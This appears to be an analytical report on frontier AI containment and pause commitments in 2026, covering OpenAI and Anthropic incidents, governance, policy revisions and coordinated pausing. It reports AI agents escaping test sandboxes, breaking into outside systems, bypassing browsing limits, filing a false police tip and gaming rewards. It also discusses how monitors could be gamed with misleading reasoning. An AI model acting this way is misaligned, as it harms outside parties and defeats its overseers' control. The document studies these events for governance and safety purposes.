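In October, OpenAI described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how it was resuming frontier training. The company had built offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the barriers around them. The models found weaknesses in even the hardened systems.

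OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same line, in mid-November. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement. In August, the possibility of a Critical rating had been reason enough to stop work, but three months later OpenAI sold a model that had the rating. The release can be consistent with the framework, which calls for a pause until the safeguards are good enough. But the public can infer very little from a rating alone about whether a company will hold a model back, because that depends on the safeguards. OpenAI does not claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach. In the week of the release, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped testing environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

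### Anthropic's pauses and the actions on real websites

Anthropic had been stopping parts of its work since the winter, mostly without announcing it at the time. In February, it noticed that a model in training had begun gaming its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. In April, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use and returned those to use only after fixing them.

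After the incidents it reported in July, Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside parties and, more briefly, its own tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. The two accounts may be compatible if the company meant its overall pace, but "pause" has little definite meaning when each company decides which work to count.

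Before the outside tests restarted, Anthropic asked its partners to follow new rules, some of which take almost no effort. Partners should confirm that every task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the test. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access when they did, and it thinks this may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real.

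On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data its owners had restricted, and bypassing limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

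*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the danger to other people's websites during tests. It also makes the tests less like the work customers give the model, so the company may learn less about how Claude behaves on the open web before customers encounter that behavior.

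In one of the cases in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Fortune reported that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the case, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The harm was small, but a more plausible false tip could have taken up detectives' time for the full two months.

### Shutdown and emergency plans

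Under OpenAI's August rules, an hour could pass between a warning and a stop. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a possible problem, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. In a separate account of its long-running models, OpenAI described one that got past a restriction in about an hour.

By November, the company could stop its models much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks models running on its research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. If the system fails, the models stop too. EconoTimes adds that work now pauses automatically if a research model reaches the internet, which removes the half hour of human judgment when it would matter most.

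Such a switch works on computers the company controls. In July, the agents had already run code on other companies' servers, and stopping their output at OpenAI would not by itself have removed anything they left there. The company would have even less control over a stolen or escaped copy. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

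Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code requires the model itself to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if the only way to complete it is to break a rule. The second requirement fits what went wrong at OpenAI. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A model willing to report failure would have had much less reason to look elsewhere. But a company still has to train the model to follow the code, so the code offers the least protection against a model whose training has gone wrong, which is the one the company would most need to shut down.

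Hastings-Woodhouse offers a more complete emergency plan, written for a project in which the US government has taken over AGI development. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would need a positive argument that continuing was safe. Staff would have to report worrying abilities well before they reached the level at which work must stop, so that leaders had time to prepare. The project would have response plans ready for events such as the theft of the weights, the discovery of an unacceptable risk or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

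For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to carry critical intelligence to the president. According to a declassified report, such messages had taken nine and a half hours to arrive, and within a year of the system's launch they took under an hour. A similar system could have helped OpenAI in May, when one team had seen the warning signs but the people who later needed them had not. But a fast channel only helps if the sender realises the news is urgent, and OpenAI says nobody yet understood the broader implications.

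Most of this plan would work inside a private company, which could write it into its safety framework. Unlike a company, the government project could call on state security agencies to protect the weights and would face no domestic competitor during a pause. A company's plan would also have to cover what happens after a model escapes, including who warns the owners of affected systems (Hugging Face had to discover its intrusion itself), who cancels stolen passwords and which cloud providers to call.

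### Whether containment comes too late

Critics of release-based rules argue that a company will already be using a dangerous model internally by the time it promises to contain the model. The events of 2026 largely support them. The model behind the Hugging Face incident was only for internal use, so a promise not to release it would have made no difference. The damage also came before the Critical finding, which was about a different model. Hastings-Woodhouse had warned a year earlier that catastrophic risks could arise during training or internal use, through theft, misuse by developers or a model escaping control.

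The time that companies took to notice their own incidents is further evidence.

| Incident | When it began | When the company recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | First signs in late May 2026 | 19–20 July | Almost 8 weeks |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | January 2026 | August | About 7 months |
| Claude's false tip to the police | July 2026 | About September | About 2 months, including reporting |

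Anthropic at first missed the January case despite looking for such incidents. SecurityWeek reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a separate batch, which it found while gathering material for METR. A rule requiring a pause within a week of an incident would have had no effect for seven months. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, as saying that researchers inside the labs had found the problem more widespread and longer-lasting than they first thought. His account is second-hand, but it fits these delays.

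Internal use can also spread a model's influence in ways that a pause does not reverse. If a company decides it can't trust a model that has been writing its code for six months, someone has to recheck all of that code, which may include the software that monitors the model. This will matter more if OpenAI is right that AI models will soon do most of its security work. Anthropic automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before accepting them, which helps only if the reviewing model doesn't share the faults of the one that wrote the code.

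Late containment still has some value. The agents were still active when OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July, and by then they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. They could have done more with another week. Companies can also undo some harm to the model, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of training. The incidents so far have been limited. Anthropic found that its models in the earlier cases had stuck to their assigned exercises, had not tried to hide what they did, and had sometimes tried to stop. The objection would be much stronger if a model concealed its actions, because the company might never learn that it had anything to contain.

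The measures also differ in how long they take. A company can stop a training run in minutes, but Anthropic's security drive lasted from April to early summer, and OpenAI was still moving work into secure environments a month after it discovered the break-in. If a commitment starts both fast and slow measures only once the trigger is met, the company must either stop almost everything for several months or carry on without adequate protection. The slow measures therefore need to start when the company forecasts that it will meet the trigger.

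OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier. Under the process it published in November, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and another before public release. This answers the objection for ordinary internal use, provided the reviewers are willing to withhold approval. It does less for training and testing, which happen before the first review and produced the worst incidents of the year. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would add a check during training. In September, OpenAI was still working on the framework for this, and it described a full safety case, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal.

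## Who inside the company decides, and who can change the rules

A safety review protects people only if the reviewers can refuse approval and nobody above them can quietly reverse the refusal. Most safety frameworks state that "we" will determine whether a model has met a threshold. At OpenAI and Anthropic, that decision belongs first to the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue. Companies differ in who can overrule the chief executive and in how easily the people bound by a framework can rewrite it.

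### Who can overrule the chief executive

| Company | Who decides first | Who can overrule them | Who chooses the overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's board, which picks its own members |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | The board | A trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders can elect the other three |
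| Google DeepMind | Executives and internal safety councils | Alphabet's management and board | Alphabet's shareholders; its two founders hold just over half of the votes |
| Meta | Senior executives | Mark Zuckerberg and the board | Shareholders; Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Executives under Elon Musk | Musk and the board | Shareholders; Musk holds most of the votes |

At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive controls the election of the board, so directors can't defy him without risking their seats. Zuckerberg or Musk could order a two-year pause without fear of an investor revolt, but nobody inside the company could force either of them to pause. Google DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021.

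OpenAI's arrangement dates from its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit Foundation appoints and removes the directors of the for-profit company. The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend its meetings. Otherwise the two boards overlapped heavily at the restructuring, when nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board.

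### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides power among more groups. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors and shareholders elect three. The seven co-founders jointly own a single special share that carries 50.1% of the shareholder vote, so they can fill those three seats alone. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested.

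*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. The founders keep their 50.1% even if they give away nearly all their ordinary shares. They lose it only when fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days.

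The trust has not always had a board majority in practice. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties. If the trust's directors had wanted to stop a model and the others had disagreed, Amodei could have decided the matter, unless he had a conflict of interest.

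Under Anthropic's policy, the company's experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" about the model. This holds even if the experts think the model has crossed a threshold and Amodei does not. The two officers then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the trust. The report needs approval from both bodies only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the danger anyway.

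In other cases, the trust can demand an outside review of the report, a power it gained in April 2026. It can also replace the directors it elected, and the new directors could then dismiss the chief executive. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. That leaves them to choose between demanding a review and replacing directors. OpenAI's committee can stop a single release, which should be easier than replacing the people in charge.

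The trust may have other powers that aren't public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. According to loops, Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Loops wants Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, which presumably also contains the procedure for dissolving the trust.

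Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support this reading, though outsiders may be more willing than AI researchers to question what everyone at the company takes for granted. The trustees would still have to judge a technical report written by people who know far more about the model than they do.

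Overseers also need to be told about problems. Anthropic promises the trust regular briefings, gives the board quarterly updates on reported breaches of the policy, and shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. These measures don't help if the company has missed the problem, as Anthropic did for seven months with the January 2026 break-in.

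### The 2023 crisis at OpenAI

The best-known test of such a structure came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with the directors. Four of the six directors made the decision. Legally, they needed nobody else's approval, and investors had no vote.

Altman was back within five days of his dismissal. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, they would have kept their legal authority but might have lost nearly everyone who knew how to build or run the models.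 They agreed to bring him back, and all but one of those who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

The crisis was not a clean test of a safety trigger. The directors had no published threshold to cite and gave the staff very little explanation. An outside law firm later found that the board had acted within its authority, but not out of concern about product safety. A board that could show employees a failed test and a rule requiring a pause might have kept more of their support. The directors also had poor information. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

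Anthropic's structure gives investors little formal power, but its board can still face financial pressure. Amazon and Google own large stakes without general voting rights, and they also supply the company with computing power. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all of them for computing, fall due in the year after September 2026. That is roughly $194 million a day, and Anthropic would presumably still owe most of it if it paused training. The $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its share sale would cover about 20 months at that rate, so it could afford a pause of several months. A longer pause would probably require new terms from its suppliers.

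Anthropic's employees have more formal power than OpenAI's employees had in 2023. If Mowshowitz is right about the share classes, they could help the founders overrule the trust without having to threaten to resign. They could use this power to stop a reckless trust, but also to override a cautious one, and employees who own shares could lose money from a pause in development.

### Whether boards can do the job at all

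Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, argued soon after the crisis that no company structure could handle the catastrophic risks of AI. According to Board Agenda's December 2023 summary of his case, a company serious about a social purpose has to restrain both its investors and its executives. Even then, the profit motive tends to override that purpose over time, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Tallarita knew of no design that had prevented it. He also thought that a safety-minded board would be too late to switch off an AI system that had become uncontrollable.

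He argued that independence from investors does not solve this, because independent directors still need a reason to pursue the social goal. He suggested outside scrutiny of their decisions and incentives tied to that goal. He also wanted directors with more "cognitive distance", meaning they see the risks differently from the developers. The OpenAI board that dismissed Altman may have had too little of this distance because it contained many AI experts. By this standard, the unusual backgrounds of Anthropic's trustees are an advantage.

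The main reply is that boards and executives can act sooner than legislatures. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra within a day of its August assessment, while a new law would have taken at least months. Companies also see internal models long before any regulator does. Tallarita partly agrees. He thinks good governance can help during a transitional phase, but he expects governments to take over.

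The speed of internal control is an advantage only when the people in charge want to act. A board that depends on management for information learns of a danger after management does. Even when a board's legal power is undisputed, its decision may not last, as when OpenAI's board removed the CEO in 2023 and he was reinstated within a week. Law is better suited to cases where a company knows about the danger but would rather continue, because employees can't reverse a public authority's decision by threatening to resign from the company. But a public authority can be slow, badly informed or politically compromised, so internal control is still worth having in the meantime.

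The record of structures like Anthropic's is too short to support firm conclusions. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, cites work from Harvard Law identifying only three for-profit companies that have ever had mission guardians with power over investors. Ben & Jerry's, which has an independent board inside a larger corporation, has accused its parent company of dismissing the ice cream maker's chief executive over political activism.

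### How the promises to pause changed

Experts largely agreed on good practice before Anthropic or OpenAI had published a framework, so disagreement was not the main obstacle to firm rules. In spring 2023, for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices, and 51 responded. On average, 85% of respondents agreed that companies should adopt a given practice, and 98% supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits of models. Company employees were more favourable overall than academics or people from civil society.

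Support was weakest for practices that involved competitors or slower progress. On a scale from −2 to 2, average support was 0.4 for notifying other labs, 0.6 for avoiding sudden jumps in capability, and 0.7 for letting labs scrutinise one another. The researchers chose the experts themselves, so the results may not represent the whole field. They also asked what companies should do, which is easier to answer than what a company should do when its rivals refuse to do the same. Anthropic later changed its policy because of that difficulty.

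| Version of Anthropic's policy | What it meant for a pause | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training if capabilities outrun the required safety measures, with possible loosening in an extreme emergency | First version |
| 2.0, October 2024 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic might lower them if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones | Fewer fixed testing methods, which Anthropic said could quickly become outdated |
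| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | Same basic promise | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance; narrower security standard |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay required only in certain situations that depend on competitors | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Same, with a statement that Anthropic may also pause in other cases | More power for the trust over outside reviews; clearer thresholds |

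PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each level of capability to measures meant to keep risk acceptable. Version 3.0 turned much of this into industry recommendations that Anthropic won't commit to meeting alone.

Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. It says that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic conceded in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

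Anthropic's current policy requires a delay in two situations. Anthropic must delay when it is clearly ahead, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if it hasn't shown that its model is safe. It must also delay when every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, until it can match their safety. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

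This leaves out a close race with at least one careless competitor, which seems the most likely situation and perhaps the most dangerous. Anthropic might pause voluntarily in that case, but the policy doesn't require it to. The company argues that a pause might do the least good there. Outsiders can't easily test that claim because it depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals and how much it thinks its own research is worth.

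In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the rewrite abandons many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes at Anthropic but was not there when it made the commitments, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Even if he is right about the strategy, that does not settle whether Anthropic owed something to the people who had relied on the commitments. If the company had always meant to pause only if others did, it could have written that condition into the policy in 2023.

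On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold, and two weeks later it replaced the policy. Similarly, in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic argued that the relevant biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model. Neither case shows that Anthropic changed a rule to let a model through, but a company that changes its rules just before they would apply will have trouble proving that this wasn't the reason.

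*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* takes a harsher view. It reports that SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after version 2.0 and to 1.7 a year later. It adds that each weakening came at a higher company valuation. The falling score is better evidence than the valuations, because Anthropic's value rose so steadily that almost any change would have coincided with a new high.

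OpenAI has revised its framework less often. In the first version, from December 2023, it promised to develop a model further only if the risk after safeguards was "high" or below, and to release it only if the risk was "medium" or below. The April 2025 version replaced these scores with the High and Critical capability levels. It still required OpenAI to halt development at Critical, a rule the company applied only in part to Astra in August 2026.

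The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that danger. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

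Those conditions are stricter than anything in Anthropic's earlier clause, but they still let companies lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one. If three companies' safeguards scored 90, 80 and 40 on an agreed scale and the third company released a dangerous model, the other two could each drop to 41 and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's test of overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI would apply that test to itself.

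### Making a promise harder to undo

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the internal safety group reviews changes to the framework and management decides whether to adopt them, as with other decisions under the framework. At both companies, the people who would have to order a pause also have a large role in changing the rule that requires one.

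A notice period would give employees, trustees and outsiders time to object, but it would also keep mistaken rules in force for longer. Anthropic issued five versions of its rules from 24 February to 8 July 2026. With 90 days' notice, the clarifications of 2 April would not have taken effect until 1 July. A company could let stricter rules start at once and delay only the looser ones, but version 3.0 both added reporting duties and removed the general promise to pause. Someone independent would have to decide whether such a revision counts as stricter or looser.

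Outside consent offers more protection, because the company can't just wait for objections to die down. Anthropic could require the trust to agree to any weakening of the policy, instead of only consulting it. OpenAI already has to notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance, though notice is weaker than consent. But a small group, perhaps without much technical knowledge, could block a correction the company urgently needs. In 2024, for example, a trustee who saw every deletion as a weakening of the policy might have kept Anthropic's unworkable sixfold safety buffer.

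A company could also put the promise in its charter, which is harder to amend than a policy. This helps less when the people being restrained control the vote, as Anthropic's founders do on general shareholder matters. Companies can also change their legal form. xAI started as a benefit corporation, which has a duty to consider the public good, but had dropped that status by May 2024. A charter is a better place for the rule about who may change a technical threshold than for the threshold itself, which might be obsolete within months.

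Public change logs are the easiest option to adopt. Anthropic's log is unusually frank. In 2024 the company admitted there that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that more time would produce better tests. That may be true, but readers can see that the company loosened the rule after missing the deadline. Such candour gives critics material, so a company may describe a major change as a clarification or put off a sensible correction. A log also cannot stop a change, and employees who notice one may hesitate to object, particularly after OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

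None of these measures directly addresses a company rewriting its rules to let one particular model pass. The company could promise that any looser rule will apply only to models whose training starts after it publishes the change. Executives could still correct a bad threshold, but the correction wouldn't apply to a model that was about to fail. If the old rule was wrong, the company might lose months of work on a harmless system while a rival released something similar. An outside body could grant exceptions, provided it published its reasons before the company resumed work.

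## Coordinated response: getting rival companies to act together

A company that keeps its promise to pause can still make nobody safer if a competitor finishes a similar model a few weeks later. In mid-2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, acknowledged that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation it thinks is missing. It added that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, contrasts this conditional offer with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause in training, which tens of thousands of people signed. No company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

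### A game of pausing and racing

A simple game between two companies, A and B, shows why. Each company chooses whether to pause or race. The numbers are invented and represent how well each company does, with A's result first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

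Now suppose they agree to pause and have some way of catching a cheat. If A secretly races, B finds out with probability p and goes back to racing, which leaves both with 1. If B doesn't find out, A gets 5. Cheating is therefore worth, on average:

5(1 − p) + 1p = 5 − 4p

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so it pays when 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, which means when p is at least 50%.

That figure is the most favourable case, because it assumes A is certain that B will pause. With detection at exactly 50%, any doubt about B makes racing the better choice for A. With detection at 60%, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to pause. More players make this harder. If A has four rivals who decide independently, and one cheat is enough to spoil the pause, each rival would have to be about 84% likely to comply to reach that same 50%.

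False alarms also raise the detection rate required. If there is a 20% chance that B wrongly accuses an honest A and resumes racing, keeping the agreement is worth only 2.6 to A, and the chance of detecting cheating has to reach 60% before A has reason to comply.

Late detection does more damage than either. A company caught cheating late keeps part of its lead and might end up with 3 instead of 1. Cheating would then be worth 5 − 2p, so even if detection were certain, cheating would be worth the same as pausing. OpenAI needed almost eight weeks from the first warning signs to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and a rival would have had far less information.

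Some companies are also ahead of others. A leader that expects a payoff of 4 from an open race has no reason to accept a pause worth 3, however good the inspections are. A company in third place may refuse a pause that would keep it there. An agreement might have to offer different companies different terms, which would give them more to disagree about.

The game is too pessimistic because the payoff of 5 assumes that a company racing alone can enjoy its prize safely. If its executives believed that racing alone carried a 50% chance of a disaster that left them with nothing, the prize would be worth 2.5 on average, and they would rather pause whenever their rival did, even without inspections. They would still want some assurance that the rival would pause, but convincing evidence of danger could reduce the need for inspections. Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so one that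 cheats risks losing the next agreement as well as this one.

### What the proposals would require

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A careful rival comes close to AGI first | OpenAI stops competing and helps the rival | Nobody named to judge the rival or its chances |
| *Coordinated Pausing*, 2023 | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Its developer pauses, and so do others with similar models | Which models count as similar |
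| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July 2026 | None | None for companies | A request to the government, with no terms |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | None stated for the shared limits | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | The size of the limits, and permission to agree on them |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | A significantly more capable model, or a capability threshold | A wait before the model helps build the next one; blocked training or deployment | Needs legislation |
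| Altman and Brockman's proposal, November 2026 | Capability reaches an agreed limit | Show adequate safeguards before passing it | No number, checker or penalty |

Unlike the other proposals, OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause has only one side stop. The leader continues with help, so it need not fear being overtaken while it takes precautions. That would solve much of the pause game, provided the company in second place admits both that it is behind and that the leader is careful. Felstead notes that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. The charter also doesn't specify what assistance means. Lending a few safety researchers would have little effect on OpenAI's business, but handing over its computing power or model weights would end it.

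By autumn 2026 there was at least an arguable case for invoking the clause. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race, and Anthropic had told investors that it had met its own threshold for faster AI research. OpenAI kept competing, and it could argue that Anthropic was not close enough to AGI or not far enough ahead. Nothing in the charter would settle the matter. OpenAI's view of competition also seems to have changed since 2018. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman credit competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop competing with another project.

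Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more complete scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the capability, add safeguards, and resume only once they meet safety thresholds set in advance.

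The scheme has four versions, which differ in what makes the companies comply. In the loosest, each company faces public pressure but decides for itself whether to pause. In the second, the companies sign a formal agreement with one another. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. In the fourth, the law requires developers to test and to pause.

This scheme would have been demanding in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI would have had to notify Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and both would have had to stop work on any model with similar hacking skills. One advantage is that each company would have had a strong interest in its rivals' safety work. But the testers would also have known that a failed test would stop much of the industry, which would have given them an incentive to find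 a pass. A company that had fallen behind and needed a pause anyway might have welcomed a failure, since it would hold up the leaders too.

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 28 July 2026 was much less specific. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Constantin, 1,134 people signed it, all of them staff at AI companies. The letter was not binding, but it may still matter for compliance, because a company that secretly broke a pause would need engineers to do the work, and some of them would probably have signed.

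The second step of Amodei's September plan, common standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", was the one that required rival companies to act together. He acknowledged that parts of it were "legally challenging".

In November he turned the second step into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government testers or licensed third parties could block releases and internal training. Capability thresholds would stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safety and security had not kept up with its capabilities.

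The speed limit is the most concrete part. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. The resulting delay would be shorter than the wait, since researchers could go on using the older model. If the new model would have made them 20% faster, a 90-day wait would delay their next model by about 15 days. If it would have doubled their speed, the delay would be 45 days. The rule slows a company more as AI takes over more of the research, which is the process it is meant to slow. A company could weaken the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significant".

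Anthropic has adopted a version with a 14-day wait, during which the new model can still do safety and security research. On the same assumptions, this would delay the next model by about two days in the first case and a week in the second. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November until January at the earliest, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and adds that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The steps are still evidence that a company can slow down somewhat without a deal, a possibility the pause game leaves out because it has only two options.

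Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. A few months earlier, the Anthropic Institute had said that the company would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did. The two statements are in tension, though they can be reconciled if Amodei thinks rivals will never verifiably pause. In that case, the offer to pause commits Anthropic to very little.

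Altman and Brockman published their proposal the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to loosen those limits as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Constantin notes that OpenAI said its own September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which it presents as a reason for shared rules.

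The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a better starting point than a capability score in one respect, because it measures the safeguard directly. An agreement could require that monitors catch 95% of deliberately planted sabotage attempts, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Developers would then have a commercial reason to improve monitoring, because they could not train stronger models without it. But they would also have a reason to optimise for the measurement itself. A company could train its models to write reasoning that is easy for monitors to read but has little to do with what the models are doing. Without a specified threshold or an enforcer, no one can tell whether the limit would have stopped any model that exists today.

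### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

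Safety may not work as a defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more lenient about frontier AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product, but it would be risky for a company to rely on that.

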